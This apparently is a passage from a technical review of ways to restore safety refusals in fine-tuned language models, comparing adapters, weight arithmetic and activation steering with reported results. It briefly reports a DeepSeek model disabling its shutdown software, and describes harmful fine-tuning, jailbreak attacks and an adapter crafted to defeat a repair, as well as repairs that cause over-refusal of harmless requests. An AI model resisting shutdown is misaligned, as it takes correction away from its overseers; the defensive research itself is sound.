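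The adapter needed training on the whole course of the damage. In one test, the full method made 100% of answers safe, compared with 16% for an adapter trained only on the undamaged model and 9% for one trained only on the final damaged state. The repair step also needed ordinary examples. Without them, the adapter made the model repeat the same tokens, and its MMLU score fell from 68.3% to 24.7%. This supports the idea that training on refusals alone, if it goes on long enough, damages the model's other abilities.

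The same experiments included the single-example repair. The table gives the share of answers that an automatic classifier judged safe on StrongReject, another list of harmful requests.

| Harmful fine-tuning data | Model | No repair | Single example | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples (ShadowAlignment) | Llama-3.1-8B | 18% | 100% | 100% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 3% | 36% | 100% |
| 500 examples (PureBad) | Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 67% | 100% |
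| | Qwen3.5-9B | 5% | 53% | 100% |
| 1,000 examples (SafeRLHF) | Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 13% | 100% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 2% | 2% | 100% |

These results contradict the claim by Zhang and colleagues that one example is enough to restore safety, no matter how much harmful data a model was trained on. The single example restored safety completely in one case out of six and did almost nothing in two. It also cut one Llama model's accuracy on database queries from 81% to 19%, although accuracy in the other 11 task settings changed by only about a percentage point.

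The two teams used different harmful datasets, training settings, test requests and judges, so it is hard to say why their results differ so much. The amount of damage probably matters. When one team fine-tuned Qwen on the ShadowAlignment examples for 30 epochs instead of 5, the safety rate achieved with the single example fell from 36% to 23%. That team was also testing a competitor to its own method, so it had less reason to tune the competitor. Even so, a deployer can't assume, without testing, that the published example will work on its model.

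Li and colleagues tested TRACE on only two models, of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Preparing the adapter requires thousands of harmful examples and enough memory to fine-tune the entire model. For a deployer with a single damaged model, that is much more work than first training it on a few refusal examples.

### A translator for downloaded adapters

*You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem. A deployer may download a medical or legal LoRA adapter from a public site, add it to a base model, and find that the combination refuses almost nothing. The deployer has neither the adapter's training data nor a safe version of the adapter. This isn't strictly safety drift, because the base models in the study had never learned to refuse. The researchers measured success against the adapter the publisher could have made by mixing safety examples into the training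 data.

Their tool, NeWTral, is a set of neural networks that take an unsafe adapter's weights as input and produce safer ones. They trained it on pairs of adapters from eight professional fields, where the two members of each pair differed only in whether the training data included safety examples. One network makes small corrections that preserve the adapter's expertise. Another makes large corrections, and on its own it cost an average of 23 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary questions in the adapter's field, mainly because the model refused to answer them. A third network, the router, decides how to mix the two for each weight matrix:

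W(repaired) = (1 − g) × W(small correction) + g × W(large correction)

The router sets g, between 0 and 1, from simple statistics of the unsafe weights. Across seven base models, the mixture reduced the average attack success rate from about 70% to 13% and kept about 88% of the adapters' knowledge, measured by how closely answers to ordinary questions matched the originals.

It did less well on other people's adapters. On 14 adapters downloaded from Hugging Face, the share of misuse prompts that drew a coherent harmful answer fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve adapters improved, and results across all 14 ranged from a drop of 47 percentage points to a rise of 6. The test was hard because five of the adapters had to run on a base model other than the one they were trained for, but a deployer that downloads adapters faces similar variety.

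A hostile publisher could also defeat the repair. When Arazzi and colleagues altered an adapter so that NeWTral's correction would cancel out, the repaired model answered 85.0% of harmful questions, compared with 2.5% without the alteration.

NeWTral also casts some doubt on the idea that safety lies in a few shared directions. Arazzi and colleagues compared the weight changes that separated safe from unsafe adapters in different fields. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.028, so the change that made a medical adapter safe was almost unrelated to the one that made a legal adapter safe. They conclude that no single fixed direction can repair every adapter.

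This does not refute Zhang and colleagues, who measured how different examples affect the same model. Different changes to the weights can also have the same effect on behaviour, and Arazzi and colleagues found that their repairs moved the activations along a common refusal direction. TRACE suggests that their conclusion doesn't extend to every kind of fine-tuning, since one fixed adapter repaired all the tested versions of a model. The results may differ because the models TRACE repaired had once been able to refuse, whereas the base models in the NeWTral study had not.

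### Refusing more without judging better

Tests by Zhang and colleagues support the claim that training on one example can make a model refuse the harmful requests on two fixed lists, which didn't overlap with the candidate examples. The tests don't support their broader claim that one example can fully recover a model's safety alignment, because the lists contain mostly direct requests and no attacker adapted the wording.

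Repaired models can comply with harmful requests much more often when attacked. Models repaired with NeWTral complied with 12.2% of plain harmful questions, but with 27.9% when an automated attacker called PAIR kept rewriting its prompts in response to refusals, and 32.7% when the order of the words was reversed. Under both attacks, they still complied less than half as often as the unrepaired models.

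Zhang and colleagues also did not test for over-refusal. They measured task accuracy, general knowledge and conversation quality, none of which requires a model to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous. Their method of choosing the example ignores such questions too. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in TRACE, which trains the model to give the same one-sentence refusal to every harmful request. They leave borderline requests to future work.

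In one of the alternative examples that Zhang and colleagues tried, the user asks to be told something bad and the model replies that it doesn't understand the question. Training on this exchange reduced a damaged Llama's attack success rate from 95.5% to zero, although the reply never mentions harm or safety. A model may therefore need to learn little about harm to resist attacks again. It may have recovered a judgement it already had, or become more likely to decline requests in general. Testing only on harmful requests can't show which explanation is right.

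XSTest can show whether a repaired model refuses selectively, because it contains 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model trained to give a fixed refusal declined 9.2% of the harmless prompts and 76.0% of the unsafe ones. This kind of training therefore does not simply produce a model that refuses everything, although the model still complied with about a quarter of the unsafe prompts. A deployer repairing its own fine-tuned model can run XSTest on both the repaired model and the original release to check whether the repair restored the original's ability to distinguish unsafe prompts from harmless ones or only made the model refuse more often.

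A repair can also train for safety and helpfulness at once. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used 30 prompts to train VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones helpfully. In each round, they scored answers from 30 randomly altered copies of the model and moved the weights towards the best-scoring copies, with a penalty for moving far from the starting weights. This needs no more GPU memory than running the model. Latif and colleagues report fewer unsafe answers and little loss in mathematics, but Claude Opus 4.8 graded the answers in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may be specific to that grader.

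## Can safety be restored by adding and subtracting weights?

Weight arithmetic can often restore refusals that fine-tuning removed. In its simplest form, it can also worsen the model's performance on the task it was fine-tuned for, and most later methods try to limit that loss. Nearly all these methods take safe behaviour from a reference model, usually the one the upstream developer released, so they are less useful against flaws already in that model.

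### The safety vector

For a fine-tuned model, the safety-vector patch is

θ' = θ(fine-tuned) + γ × (θ(safe) − θ(unsafe))

The difference in brackets is the safety vector, and γ is its strength. The safe model is normally the released instruct model. If the unsafe model is the base model, which has had no refusal training, the difference mixes helpfulness with safety, because the training that produced the instruct model also made it more helpful. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, avoided this by making an unsafe copy of the instruct model. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. This kind of training removes safety but leaves most of the helpfulness, so the difference between the original and the copy should mainly reflect safety.

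Their method, RESTA, assumes that the deployer's fine-tuning did two things. It made a useful change for the task, and it moved the weights some distance λ backwards along the safety vector:

θ(fine-tuned) = θ(safe) + task change − λ × safety vector

θ' = θ(safe) + task change − (λ − γ) × safety vector

If γ equals λ, the patch exactly cancels the loss of safety. If γ is larger, the patched model may refuse more than the released model did. The deployer doesn't know λ, so they have to choose γ by testing.

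A model with only two weights shows how the patch can help safety and disturb the task. Suppose the first weight controls refusals and the second controls the deployer's task. The released model is (4, 1), and harmful fine-tuning turns it into (2, 2), so the safety vector is (2, −1). The deployer's own fine-tuning turns the released model into (3, 3), which improves the task and weakens refusals. Adding half of the safety vector gives

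(3, 3) + 0.5 × (2, −1) = (4, 2.5)

The refusal weight is back to 4, but the task weight has lost a quarter of its gain. With γ = 1 the result is (5, 2), so refusals are stronger than in the released model and half of the task gain is gone. The −1 in the vector is there only because harmful fine-tuning happened to change the second weight too, which has nothing to do with safety. Weights in a real model don't have such separate roles, so the unwanted part of the vector is hard to identify.

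### RESTA's results

Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five datasets, three of general instructions (in Chinese, Hindi and English), one of code and one of mathematics. They then added the safety vector with γ = 0.5 and tested the models on three sets of harmful questions. The average share of unsafe answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% after LoRA fine-tuning and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning. The 5.1% figure includes an extra step called DARE, which sets a random 30% of the fine-tuning changes to zero and enlarges the rest. Without DARE, it was about 6.2%. Average task performance fell by 2.4% with LoRA and 0.5% with full fine-tuning.

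The repair was weaker in other languages than in English. For the LoRA models tuned on Chinese and English instructions, the share of unsafe answers to 550 English questions fell from 35% to 14%. On translations of the same questions, it fell from 54% to 27% in Vietnamese and from 55% to 38% in Chinese.

Later tests on newer models often found much larger side effects. *LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), *ENCHTABLE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) each compared RESTA with their own method. The table shows each model before and after RESTA.

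| Tested by | Model and task | Unsafe or unrefused responses | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, news topics | 91% → 1% | 91% → 92% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B, news topics | 96% → 49% | 86% → 69% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B, question topics | 96% → 67% | 63% → 25% |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, code | 80.2% → 2.0% | 67.4% → 61.6% |
| | Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 47.1% → 4.2% | 59.7% → 44.3% |
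| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, detailed instructions | 60.6% → 5.2% | 83.0% → 66.5% |
| | Gemma-3-4B, detailed instructions | 48.9% → 6.5% | 84.4% → 63.6% |

The patched models in the last two rows followed instructions less well than they had before any fine-tuning. The patch can also make a model less safe. When Wu and colleagues applied RESTA to a medical model, its rate of unsafe answers to harmful questions rose from 8.3% to 23.3%.

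All three teams had a competing method to promote, and a better choice of γ might have reduced some of the losses. But a method that needs careful tuning for each model is less attractive to a deployer who wants a quick repair. One explanation for the uneven results is that RESTA's success depends on how well its harmful training data represents the safety that was lost, as Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*. If the deployer's fine-tuning damaged safety in a different way from the 100 harmful examples, the vector pushes the weights in the wrong direction.

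### Adding only part of the change

Zhou and colleagues filter the safety vector before adding it. They give the released model 128 harmful prompts together with its own refusals, and record the output of each weight matrix. Singular value decomposition then finds the r directions in which those outputs are strongest. A projection matrix P keeps the part of the safety vector that lies along these directions and discards the rest:

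θ' = θ(fine-tuned) + α × P × (θ(safe) − θ(unsafe))

In the two-weight example, a filter that kept only the first direction would turn the vector (2, −1) into (2, 0). Adding half of this filtered vector would give (4, 3), which restores refusals and keeps the whole task gain.

The number of directions r differs between weight matrices. If p(i) is direction i's share of the total energy, its contribution to the entropy is −p(i) log p(i). Zhou and colleagues add directions, strongest first, until they cover a set share of the total entropy. This rule can keep many weak directions. If one direction has 97% of the energy and three others have 1% each, a 90% energy threshold would keep only the first, but a 90% entropy threshold would keep all four.

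On the two Llama tasks in the table, this filtered patch kept accuracy at 85% and 64%, while RESTA reduced it to 69% and 25%. Both models refused every request in AdvBench. However, sorting news and questions by topic is a narrow test of side effects, and it can't show whether a model has begun to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Yi and colleagues filter the fine-tuning changes instead of the safety vector. Leaving aside an overall scaling factor, they start from the released model and add back only some of what fine-tuning changed:

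θ' = θ(safe) + m ⊙ (θ(fine-tuned) − θ(safe))

The mask m has one number between 0 and 1 for each weight, and ⊙ means that each change is multiplied by its own number. Yi and colleagues train the mask with DPO on public pairs of safer and less safe answers. The training can reduce or remove a change but can't introduce a new one. They report good safety and no large drops in performance on the same five kinds of task that RESTA covered. But the mask has as many trained numbers as the model has weights, so this repair needs far more computing resources than simple addition.

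EnchTable, a method by Wu and colleagues, is designed to reduce interference between the safety vector and the task. When they train the unsafe copy, they use an approximation in which the model's output changes in proportion to the change in its weights. Earlier research had found that vectors made this way interfere less with other abilities. They then scale the whole vector to a tenth of the size of the fine-tuning change. Finally, they multiply each layer's part of the vector by e^(−s), where s measures how much its main directions overlap with those of the fine-tuning change. A layer keeps all of its part when s = 0 and 37% of it when s = 1.

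EnchTable reduced the medical model's unsafe rate from 8.3% to 0.9%. When Wu and colleagues patched only the MLP blocks, the rate fell to 0.2%, and accuracy on medical questions barely changed, from 73.7% to 73.8%. On the code model, the full version left 4.6% of answers unsafe, compared with 2.0% for RESTA. But it worked on all three Llama models they tested, including the one that RESTA made worse.

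### Correcting the task adapter

If the deployer fine-tuned with LoRA, all the damage is in the adapter. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, correct the adapter directly, without any training or data. They need only the released instruct model and its base model, and for each layer they calculate

V = W(instruct) − W(base)

C = V Vᵀ / ‖V‖

where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns exchanged and ‖V‖ is its overall size. Multiplying the adapter's update ΔW by C emphasises the part that lies along the strongest directions of V. If ΔW and CΔW point in sufficiently different directions, Hsu and colleagues assume that the layer has moved away from safe behaviour and replace ΔW with CΔW. Llama-2-7B-Chat needed this correction in about 11% of its layers and Llama-3-8B-Instruct in up to 35%. After training on 100 purely harmful examples, the corrected Llama-2 scored 1.055 for harmfulness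 on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5.

The formula for C approximates a true projection, which takes about 250 times as long to calculate. A true projection depends only on the directions in V, but with the approximation, doubling V also doubles CΔW, and if V is small the correction nearly deletes the layer's update. This could be one reason SafeLoRA's results vary so much between models. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues found that it reduced a Gemma model's attack success rate from 48.9% to 4.0% but left a Llama model's at 62.1%, slightly above the 60.6% it had without correction.

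Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, use the same test to choose layers but repair them differently. They train a second adapter on harmful prompts with safe answers, using between 100 and 2,500 examples from a public dataset. In each layer that fails the test, they replace the task adapter's update with a weighted average of the two adapters:

ΔW(merged) = α × ΔW(task) + (1 − α) × ΔW(safe)

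The other layers keep their task updates. The safe adapter contains nothing specific to the task, so a deployer can reuse it for other fine-tuned versions of the same model.

In a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on mathematics, SafeMERGE reduced harmful answers from 28.3% to 8.8% and kept accuracy at about 78%. The result depended on the choice of layers. When Djuhera and colleagues selected layers by how far their weights had moved, ignoring the direction, 17.4% of answers were still harmful and accuracy dropped to 42.1%.

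CSULoRA, the method of Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, has no cut-off between safe and unsafe layers. It splits every adapter update into four parts, depending on whether the part's inputs and outputs lie along the main directions of V. It leaves the part that matches on both sides unchanged and multiplies each of the others by

1 / (1 + E/E(ref))

Here E is the energy of that part, the sum of its squared numbers. E(ref) is the energy of the fully matching part plus 5% of the total. Suppose the fully matching part has energy 4 and the other three have 4, 1 and 1. Then E(ref) is 4.5, and CSULoRA multiplies the largest of those three by 0.53 and the other two by 0.82. The parts that dominate the update therefore shrink most, but none disappears. CSULoRA then converts the result back into a LoRA adapter of the original rank.

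Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested CSULoRA on adapters trained on 19,000 harmless examples and 1,000 harmful ones. CSULoRA reduced the Llama model's attack success rate from 60.6% to 1.7%, while the model's instruction-following score fell from 83.0% to 79.2%. For Gemma, attack success fell from 48.9% to about 1.4% and the instruction-following score rose slightly. The researchers detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, so the test didn't measure how harmful the remaining answers were.

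### Do these directions represent safety?

SafeLoRA and CSULoRA assume that the main directions of V are related to safety. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models and found little support for it.

In one experiment they fine-tuned some models on mathematics problems and others on harmful answers. They then kept only the part of each weight change that lay along the main directions of V. The mathematics models solved more problems than with random directions that kept the same amount of energy, and the harmful models gave more harmful answers. Any change along the main directions of V therefore seems to have a large effect, whether good or bad.

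They also tried the reverse, fine-tuning models on mathematics data mixed with harmful examples and then removing the part of the weight change that lay along V. Harmfulness fell about as fast as it did when they removed random directions, and mathematics accuracy fell faster. They got similar results when they replaced V with the weight change produced by training a base model only on safe answers.

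A useful correction may still be possible despite these findings, because CSULoRA separated harmful behaviour from useful behaviour in its own tests. But those tests may have been favourable, because the useful skill was following detailed instructions. That is close to what instruct training teaches, so much of it may lie along V anyway. A skill further from instruct training could suffer more. Wu and colleagues found that SafeLoRA reduced a mathematics model's score on GSM8K from 77.8% to 3.6%, while its unsafe rate rose from 47.1% to 57.6%. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues themselves call the directions only a proxy for safety.

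### The Safety Direction Adapter

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) derives a safety direction v from the model's activations instead of from a difference between weights, so it needs neither a base model nor an unsafe copy. It finds v as one would find a refusal direction, by comparing the released instruct model's average activations on harmful and benign prompts.

They then change the matrices that write to the residual stream:

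W' = W + ΔW, where ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

The effect follows from multiplying out. For an input x, the original matrix produces the output h = Wx. The patched matrix produces

h' = Wx + λv(vᵀWx) = h + λ(v·h)v

The number v·h is the amount that the layer already writes along v. Since v has length 1, the new amount is

v·h' = (1 + λ)(v·h)

and the output in every other direction stays the same. With v = (1, 0), λ = 0.2 and h = (0.5, 2), the result is (0.6, 2). An output of (0, 2) doesn't change at all, and (−0.5, 2) becomes (−0.6, 2). So the patch amplifies whatever the layer already writes along v, in either direction. Ordinary activation steering, by contrast, adds the same vector whatever the layer has written.

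The change ΔW is a column of numbers, v, multiplied by a row of numbers, vᵀW, so it is a LoRA adapter of rank 1. Han and Takahashi favour versions in which each layer has its own direction and λ is 0.2 for small models. Finding the directions for a model with 1 to 2 billion parameters takes one or two minutes on a single GPU. A negative λ weakens the same signal, and λ = −1 removes it. Han and Takahashi therefore recommend reviewing these adapters for possible misuse before publishing them.

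They make one adapter for each released model and add it to any version fine-tuned from that model. The W inside the stored adapter therefore appears to be the released model's matrix. If so, the patch adds what the released layer would have written along v for the same input:

h' = W(fine-tuned)x + λ(v·W(released)x)v

The two formulas give nearly the same result if fine-tuning changed the layer only slightly. If fine-tuning removed the signal from that layer, the second formula can restore some of it.

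SPECTRA, the method in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, adds a filter to the same kind of edit. Its update is αr(rᵀΠW), where r is the released model's refusal direction and Π keeps only the output directions that are most active on harmful prompts. The output becomes

h' = h + βr, with β = α × r·(Πh)

If an output doesn't overlap with those directions, β = 0 and the patch doesn't affect it. An output from a harmful prompt should give a larger β and a stronger push towards refusal. The filter will be less selective if harmless prompts use the same directions, and Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and helpful prompts activate overlapping regions.

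The SPECTRA experiments also show that adding the released model's refusal direction can work better than adding the fine-tuned model's own. On a Llama-2 model fine-tuned for medicine, the researchers tested an unfiltered version of the edit against GCG, an attack that searches for text that makes a model comply. Adding the released model's direction reduced the attack's success rate from 31% to 4%. Adding the fine-tuned model's direction at the same layer reduced it only to 25%.

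### What a reference model can't supply

A repair that borrows from the upstream model can strengthen that model's refusals, even beyond their original level, but it can't supply a distinction that the model never learned. This limit is inferred from how the methods work, and none of the papers tests it directly.

To assess it, one has to know where each method gets its safe behaviour:

| Method | Taken from the released models | Added from outside |
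|---|---|---|
| RESTA | Instruct weights | 100 harmful questions with harmful answers |
| Subspace fusion (Yi and colleagues) | Instruct weights | Pairs of safer and less safe answers, to train the mask |
| LSSF | Instruct weights and refusals | 500 harmful questions with harmful answers; 128 harmful prompts |
| EnchTable | Instruct and base weights | Harmful questions with harmful answers |
| SafeLoRA, CSULoRA | Instruct and base weights | Nothing |
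| SafeMERGE | Instruct and base weights | 100 to 2,500 harmful prompts with safe answers |
| Safety Direction Adapter | Instruct weights and activations | Harmful and benign prompts, without answers |

There is good evidence that borrowed repairs can make a model safer than it was at release. When Han and Takahashi added their adapter to the undamaged release versions of the instruct models, the small models' safety scores rose. CSULoRA, which uses no outside data, left the Llama model with an attack success rate of 1.7%, compared with 2.7% at release, although that difference is small. SafeMERGE's model gave 8.8% harmful answers, compared with 11.3% for the original, but this isn't evidence for borrowed repairs because its safe adapter was trained on outside answers.

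The second half of the claim follows most clearly from the formula for the Safety Direction Adapter. Suppose a layer writes 0.5 along v for a harmful request that the model refuses, 0.1 for a harmless request, and 0.1 for a harmful request that the model fails to recognise as harmful. With λ = 0.2, the three values become 0.6, 0.12 and 0.12. Raising the third value to 0.5 would take λ = 4, which would also raise the harmless request's value to 0.5. No value of λ can separate the last two requests, because the patch multiplies the difference between them, which is zero.

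Research on activation steering supports this. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that steering worked better when a model's activations clearly separated examples of the target behaviour from examples of its opposite, and was unreliable when no consistent direction represented the behaviour. RESTA's results in other languages also fit. The released Llama-2 gave unsafe answers to 2% of the English questions, 10% of the Vietnamese and 15% of the Chinese, and the repaired models were least safe in the languages where the released model had been least safe. But the harmful examples used to make the safety vector came from an English question set, which could also explain the pattern.

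This limit applies only when the model represents no usable difference between the requests, and unsafe behavior doesn't prove that, because a model can represent a distinction without acting on it. Two requests that look the same along the refusal direction may differ along another, which a deployer could find and amplify. To investigate, a deployer can collect prompts that trigger the flaw and similar prompts that should be handled normally, then check whether some direction in the released model's activations separates new examples of each. If none does, amplification is unlikely to help. A clear separation is only a promising sign, since the direction might reflect a difference in topic or wording.

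One could also object that a safety vector could contain something the released model didn't know, because the data used to make the unsafe copy comes from outside. A deployer might train a copy to show the flaw more strongly, then subtract the resulting weight change. This would probably work poorly if the released model already had the flaw in full, because training a model on behaviour it already shows changes its weights very little, and the vector would contain little about the flaw. Training a safer copy avoids that problem, but the new distinction comes from the training examples, and the arithmetic only transfers it to other versions of the model.

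How to fix an inherited flaw depends on what the released model can already do. If it refuses some requests of a certain kind but not others, amplifying its refusals may be enough. The DeepSeek model that disabled its shutdown software may also have a behaviour to amplify, because it acted very differently when told to allow shutdown. A deployer could look for a direction that separates its activations with and without that instruction. The ordinary refusal direction would probably be the wrong choice, since the flaw occurs while the model is carrying out a legitimate task. If a model never shows the right behaviour, the deployer needs outside examples, as in SafeMERGE or the adapters trained on a safer teacher's answers.

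Using the released model as the reference for safe behaviour can undo a deployer's repair. Suppose DeepSeek R1's instruct training made it evade questions on censored topics, and a deployer then trained a LoRA adapter to make it answer them. The difference V between the instruct and base weights would contain the censorship along with the safety training, so SafeLoRA or CSULoRA could treat the deployer's correction as a departure from safe behaviour and shrink it.

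## What does steering a model's activations at run time achieve?

Steering can make a model refuse most of the attacks that used to work on it, often after less than an hour of preparation and with no change to the weights. The simplest form also makes the model refuse harmless requests and can destroy its ability to do mathematics. Newer methods avoid most of this damage by steering some inputs more than others. But a steering vector can still change behaviour not obviously related to its purpose, and researchers can only partly predict these side effects.

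### Making and adding a vector

The vector v for refusal is, as before, the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. While the model generates an answer, the serving software adds it to the activations h at one or more layers:

h' = h + αv

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives v = (2, 0). If a disguised harmful request produces (1, 4), adding v with α = 1 moves it to (3, 4), so its first number matches the harmful average. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common but keeps any consistent difference, even an irrelevant one, such as harmful prompts being longer.

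How well steering works depends on where the deployer reads the activations used to make the steering vector. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for 20 behaviours, from refusing requests to using emoji, on three models. The average success rate was 47.6% when they read the activations at the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, just before the model answered, and 19.8% when they averaged the activations over answers that already showed the behaviour. They conclude that the useful signal lies more in what the model is about to do than in what it has already written.

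The strength α is also hard to set, because steering has no effect when it is too weak and makes the text incoherent when it is too strong. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) adds that one fixed strength often works badly across different inputs.

### Why a constant push causes over-refusal

A weight edit usually affects each input differently. When an adapter changes W to W + BA, the layer's output for an input x changes by BAx, and training can make that change large for harmful prompts and small for others. A steering vector instead adds the same αv to the activations, whatever the input. *Activation Addition*, which introduced a standard version of the technique, compares steering vectors to "virtual bias terms", where a bias is a constant that a layer adds to its output.

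Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation along v exceeds 1. A disguised request for malware reaches 0.5, a harmless question about how to kill a computer process reaches 0.6, and a request for a recipe reaches 0.1. Adding 0.6 brings them to 1.1, 1.2 and 0.7, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold for refusal. The model now refuses the malware request, but also the harmless question. No other strength would make it refuse only the malware request, because steering adds the same amount to all three activations, so the harmless question always stays above the malware request.

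Real models show the same problem. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, disguised 100 harmful questions with seven jailbreaks, which are techniques for wording a request so that a model complies. A constant push raised the share of attacks that Llama-3.1-8B resisted from 48% to 100%, but it cut the share of harmless XSTest questions the model answered from 92.4% to 4.0%. With a weaker push, the model would presumably answer more harmless questions but resist fewer attacks.

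### Steering only when a test fires

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a switch. Their method, CAST, uses a second vector c, called the condition vector, which represents how harmful prompts differ from harmless ones. The steering rule becomes

h' = h + f × αv

where f is 1 if the prompt passes a test and 0 if it doesn't. The test takes the part of h that lies along c, measures its cosine similarity to the whole of h, and compares the result with a threshold. Once the test fires, the software keeps adding the vector for the rest of the answer.

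Lee and colleagues made the condition vector from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories and an equal number of everyday instructions from Alpaca. An automatic search then chose the layer and threshold that best separated the two sets. On new prompts, CAST raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen 1.5 refused from 45.8% to 90.7%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 0% to 2.2%. Hermes 2 Pro's refusals rose from 19.3% to 83.3% for harmful requests and from 1.0% to 2.4% for harmless ones.

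A deployer can also write narrower rules. Lee and colleagues made separate conditions for topics such as hate speech and legal advice, then combined them so that the model refused a prompt about either. They also reversed the test to make a model refuse everything outside one chosen topic. This worked better for topics that differ sharply from the others, such as hate speech, than for legal advice. If a flaw is confined to one subject, a rule for that subject could leave most other requests unaffected.

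Lee and colleagues took their harmless test prompts from Alpaca, the same dataset that supplied the harmless prompts for building the condition, so their low over-refusal figures are weak evidence of how CAST handles other kinds of request. When Sheng and colleagues applied CAST to three models and gave them mathematics problems, all three scored zero. They think the condition misclassified the problems as harmful. A deployer could probably prevent this by including mathematics among the harmless examples, but to prevent similar failures it would have to anticipate every kind of request its users might make.

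### AlphaSteer's null-space condition

AlphaSteer, the method that Sheng and colleagues propose, has no switch. It uses a matrix Δ to calculate a different push for each activation:

h' = h + λΔh

The push Δh should be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction r for harmful ones. To meet the first requirement, Sheng and colleagues collect the activations of many harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix H(b) and require that

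ΔH(b) = 0

Multiplying any recorded harmless activation by Δ gives zero, so steering leaves it unchanged. This holds when every row of Δ lies in the null space of H(b), the set of vectors orthogonal to every recorded harmless activation.

Singular value decomposition finds the directions that harmless activations don't use, and a projection matrix P keeps only the part of an activation that lies along them. Sheng and colleagues then write Δ = MP. Since PH(b) = 0, the condition holds whatever M is, which leaves them free to choose M for safety. They fit it by regression so that

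MPH(m) ≈ R

where the columns of H(m) are the activations of harmful prompts and every column of R is r. This regression has an exact formula, so it needs no gradual training.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, the recorded harmless prompts all produce activations like (1, 0) or (2, 0), and a harmful prompt produces (1, 1). The second number is nonzero only for the harmful prompt, so Δ can multiply r by that number. The harmful prompt then receives the full push and the harmless ones receive none. But a harmless prompt of a kind missing from the sample might produce (2, 0.5) and receive half the push. Harmless prompts are therefore protected only if they resemble the recorded ones. Even that protection is approximate, because real harmless activations have at least a small component in nearly every direction, and Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest components as zero.

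The table compares the three kinds of steering in their tests.

| Model | Steering | Jailbreaks resisted | Harmless XSTest questions answered | GSM8K mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 48% | 92.4% | 81% |
| | Constant | 100% | 4.0% | 65% |
| | CAST | 81% | 90.0% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 92% | 91.2% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 21% | 97.2% | 96% |
| | Constant | 100% | 71.6% | 1% |
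| | CAST | 67% | 93.6% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 97% | 95.6% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 25% | 82.0% | 79% |
| | Constant | 99% | 6.0% | 0% |
| | CAST | 73% | 76.4% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 98% | 79.2% | 79% |

AlphaSteer was nearly as safe as the constant push and nearly matched the unsteered model on everything else. The XSTest column is the most persuasive, because a crude refusal method gets those questions wrong. AlphaSteer's weakest result was on Llama, which resisted only 63% of attacks with the request written in a cipher. Sheng and colleagues were testing their own method against competitors, and they say they don't know whether it works on larger models or on large reasoning models.

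### Steering towards something other than refusal

Steering can also push a model towards a safe answer. *SafeSteer* (Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) made separate vectors for categories of harm such as violence and adult content, each from the difference between activations on safe and unsafe text. In the best setting for Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers about physical harm fell from 80% to zero, but the helpfulness score fell by about half and the coherence score by a third. When *SafeSteer* used ordinary instructions as the safe text, the share of unsafe answers again fell to zero, while helpfulness fell by a quarter and coherence by 15%.

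A vector can also replace an instruction. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), which describes steering software from IBM Research, gives an example of building a vector from the difference between a model's activations with and without an instruction. The same method could turn the instruction to allow shutdown into a vector for the DeepSeek model that disabled its shutdown software. No one has published a test of this, and the vector might also make the model stop work too readily.

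### One set of directions for many derivatives

SafetyLock repairs safety drift by taking directions from the released model and reusing them on models fine-tuned from it. In *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024) apply these directions to attention heads, the parallel units in each attention block. They run the released model on pairs of safe and unsafe responses to the same question. For each head, they train a simple classifier to identify the safe response from the head's activations. They keep the heads whose classifiers are most accurate on new pairs, 24 in Llama-3-8B and 48 in Llama-3-70B.

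For each of these heads, the direction θ is the average activation on the last few tokens of the safe responses minus the same average for the unsafe ones. While the derivative runs, SafetyLock adds

ασθ

to the head's output, where σ measures how much the head's activations normally vary along θ. A head with large natural variation therefore gets a larger push.

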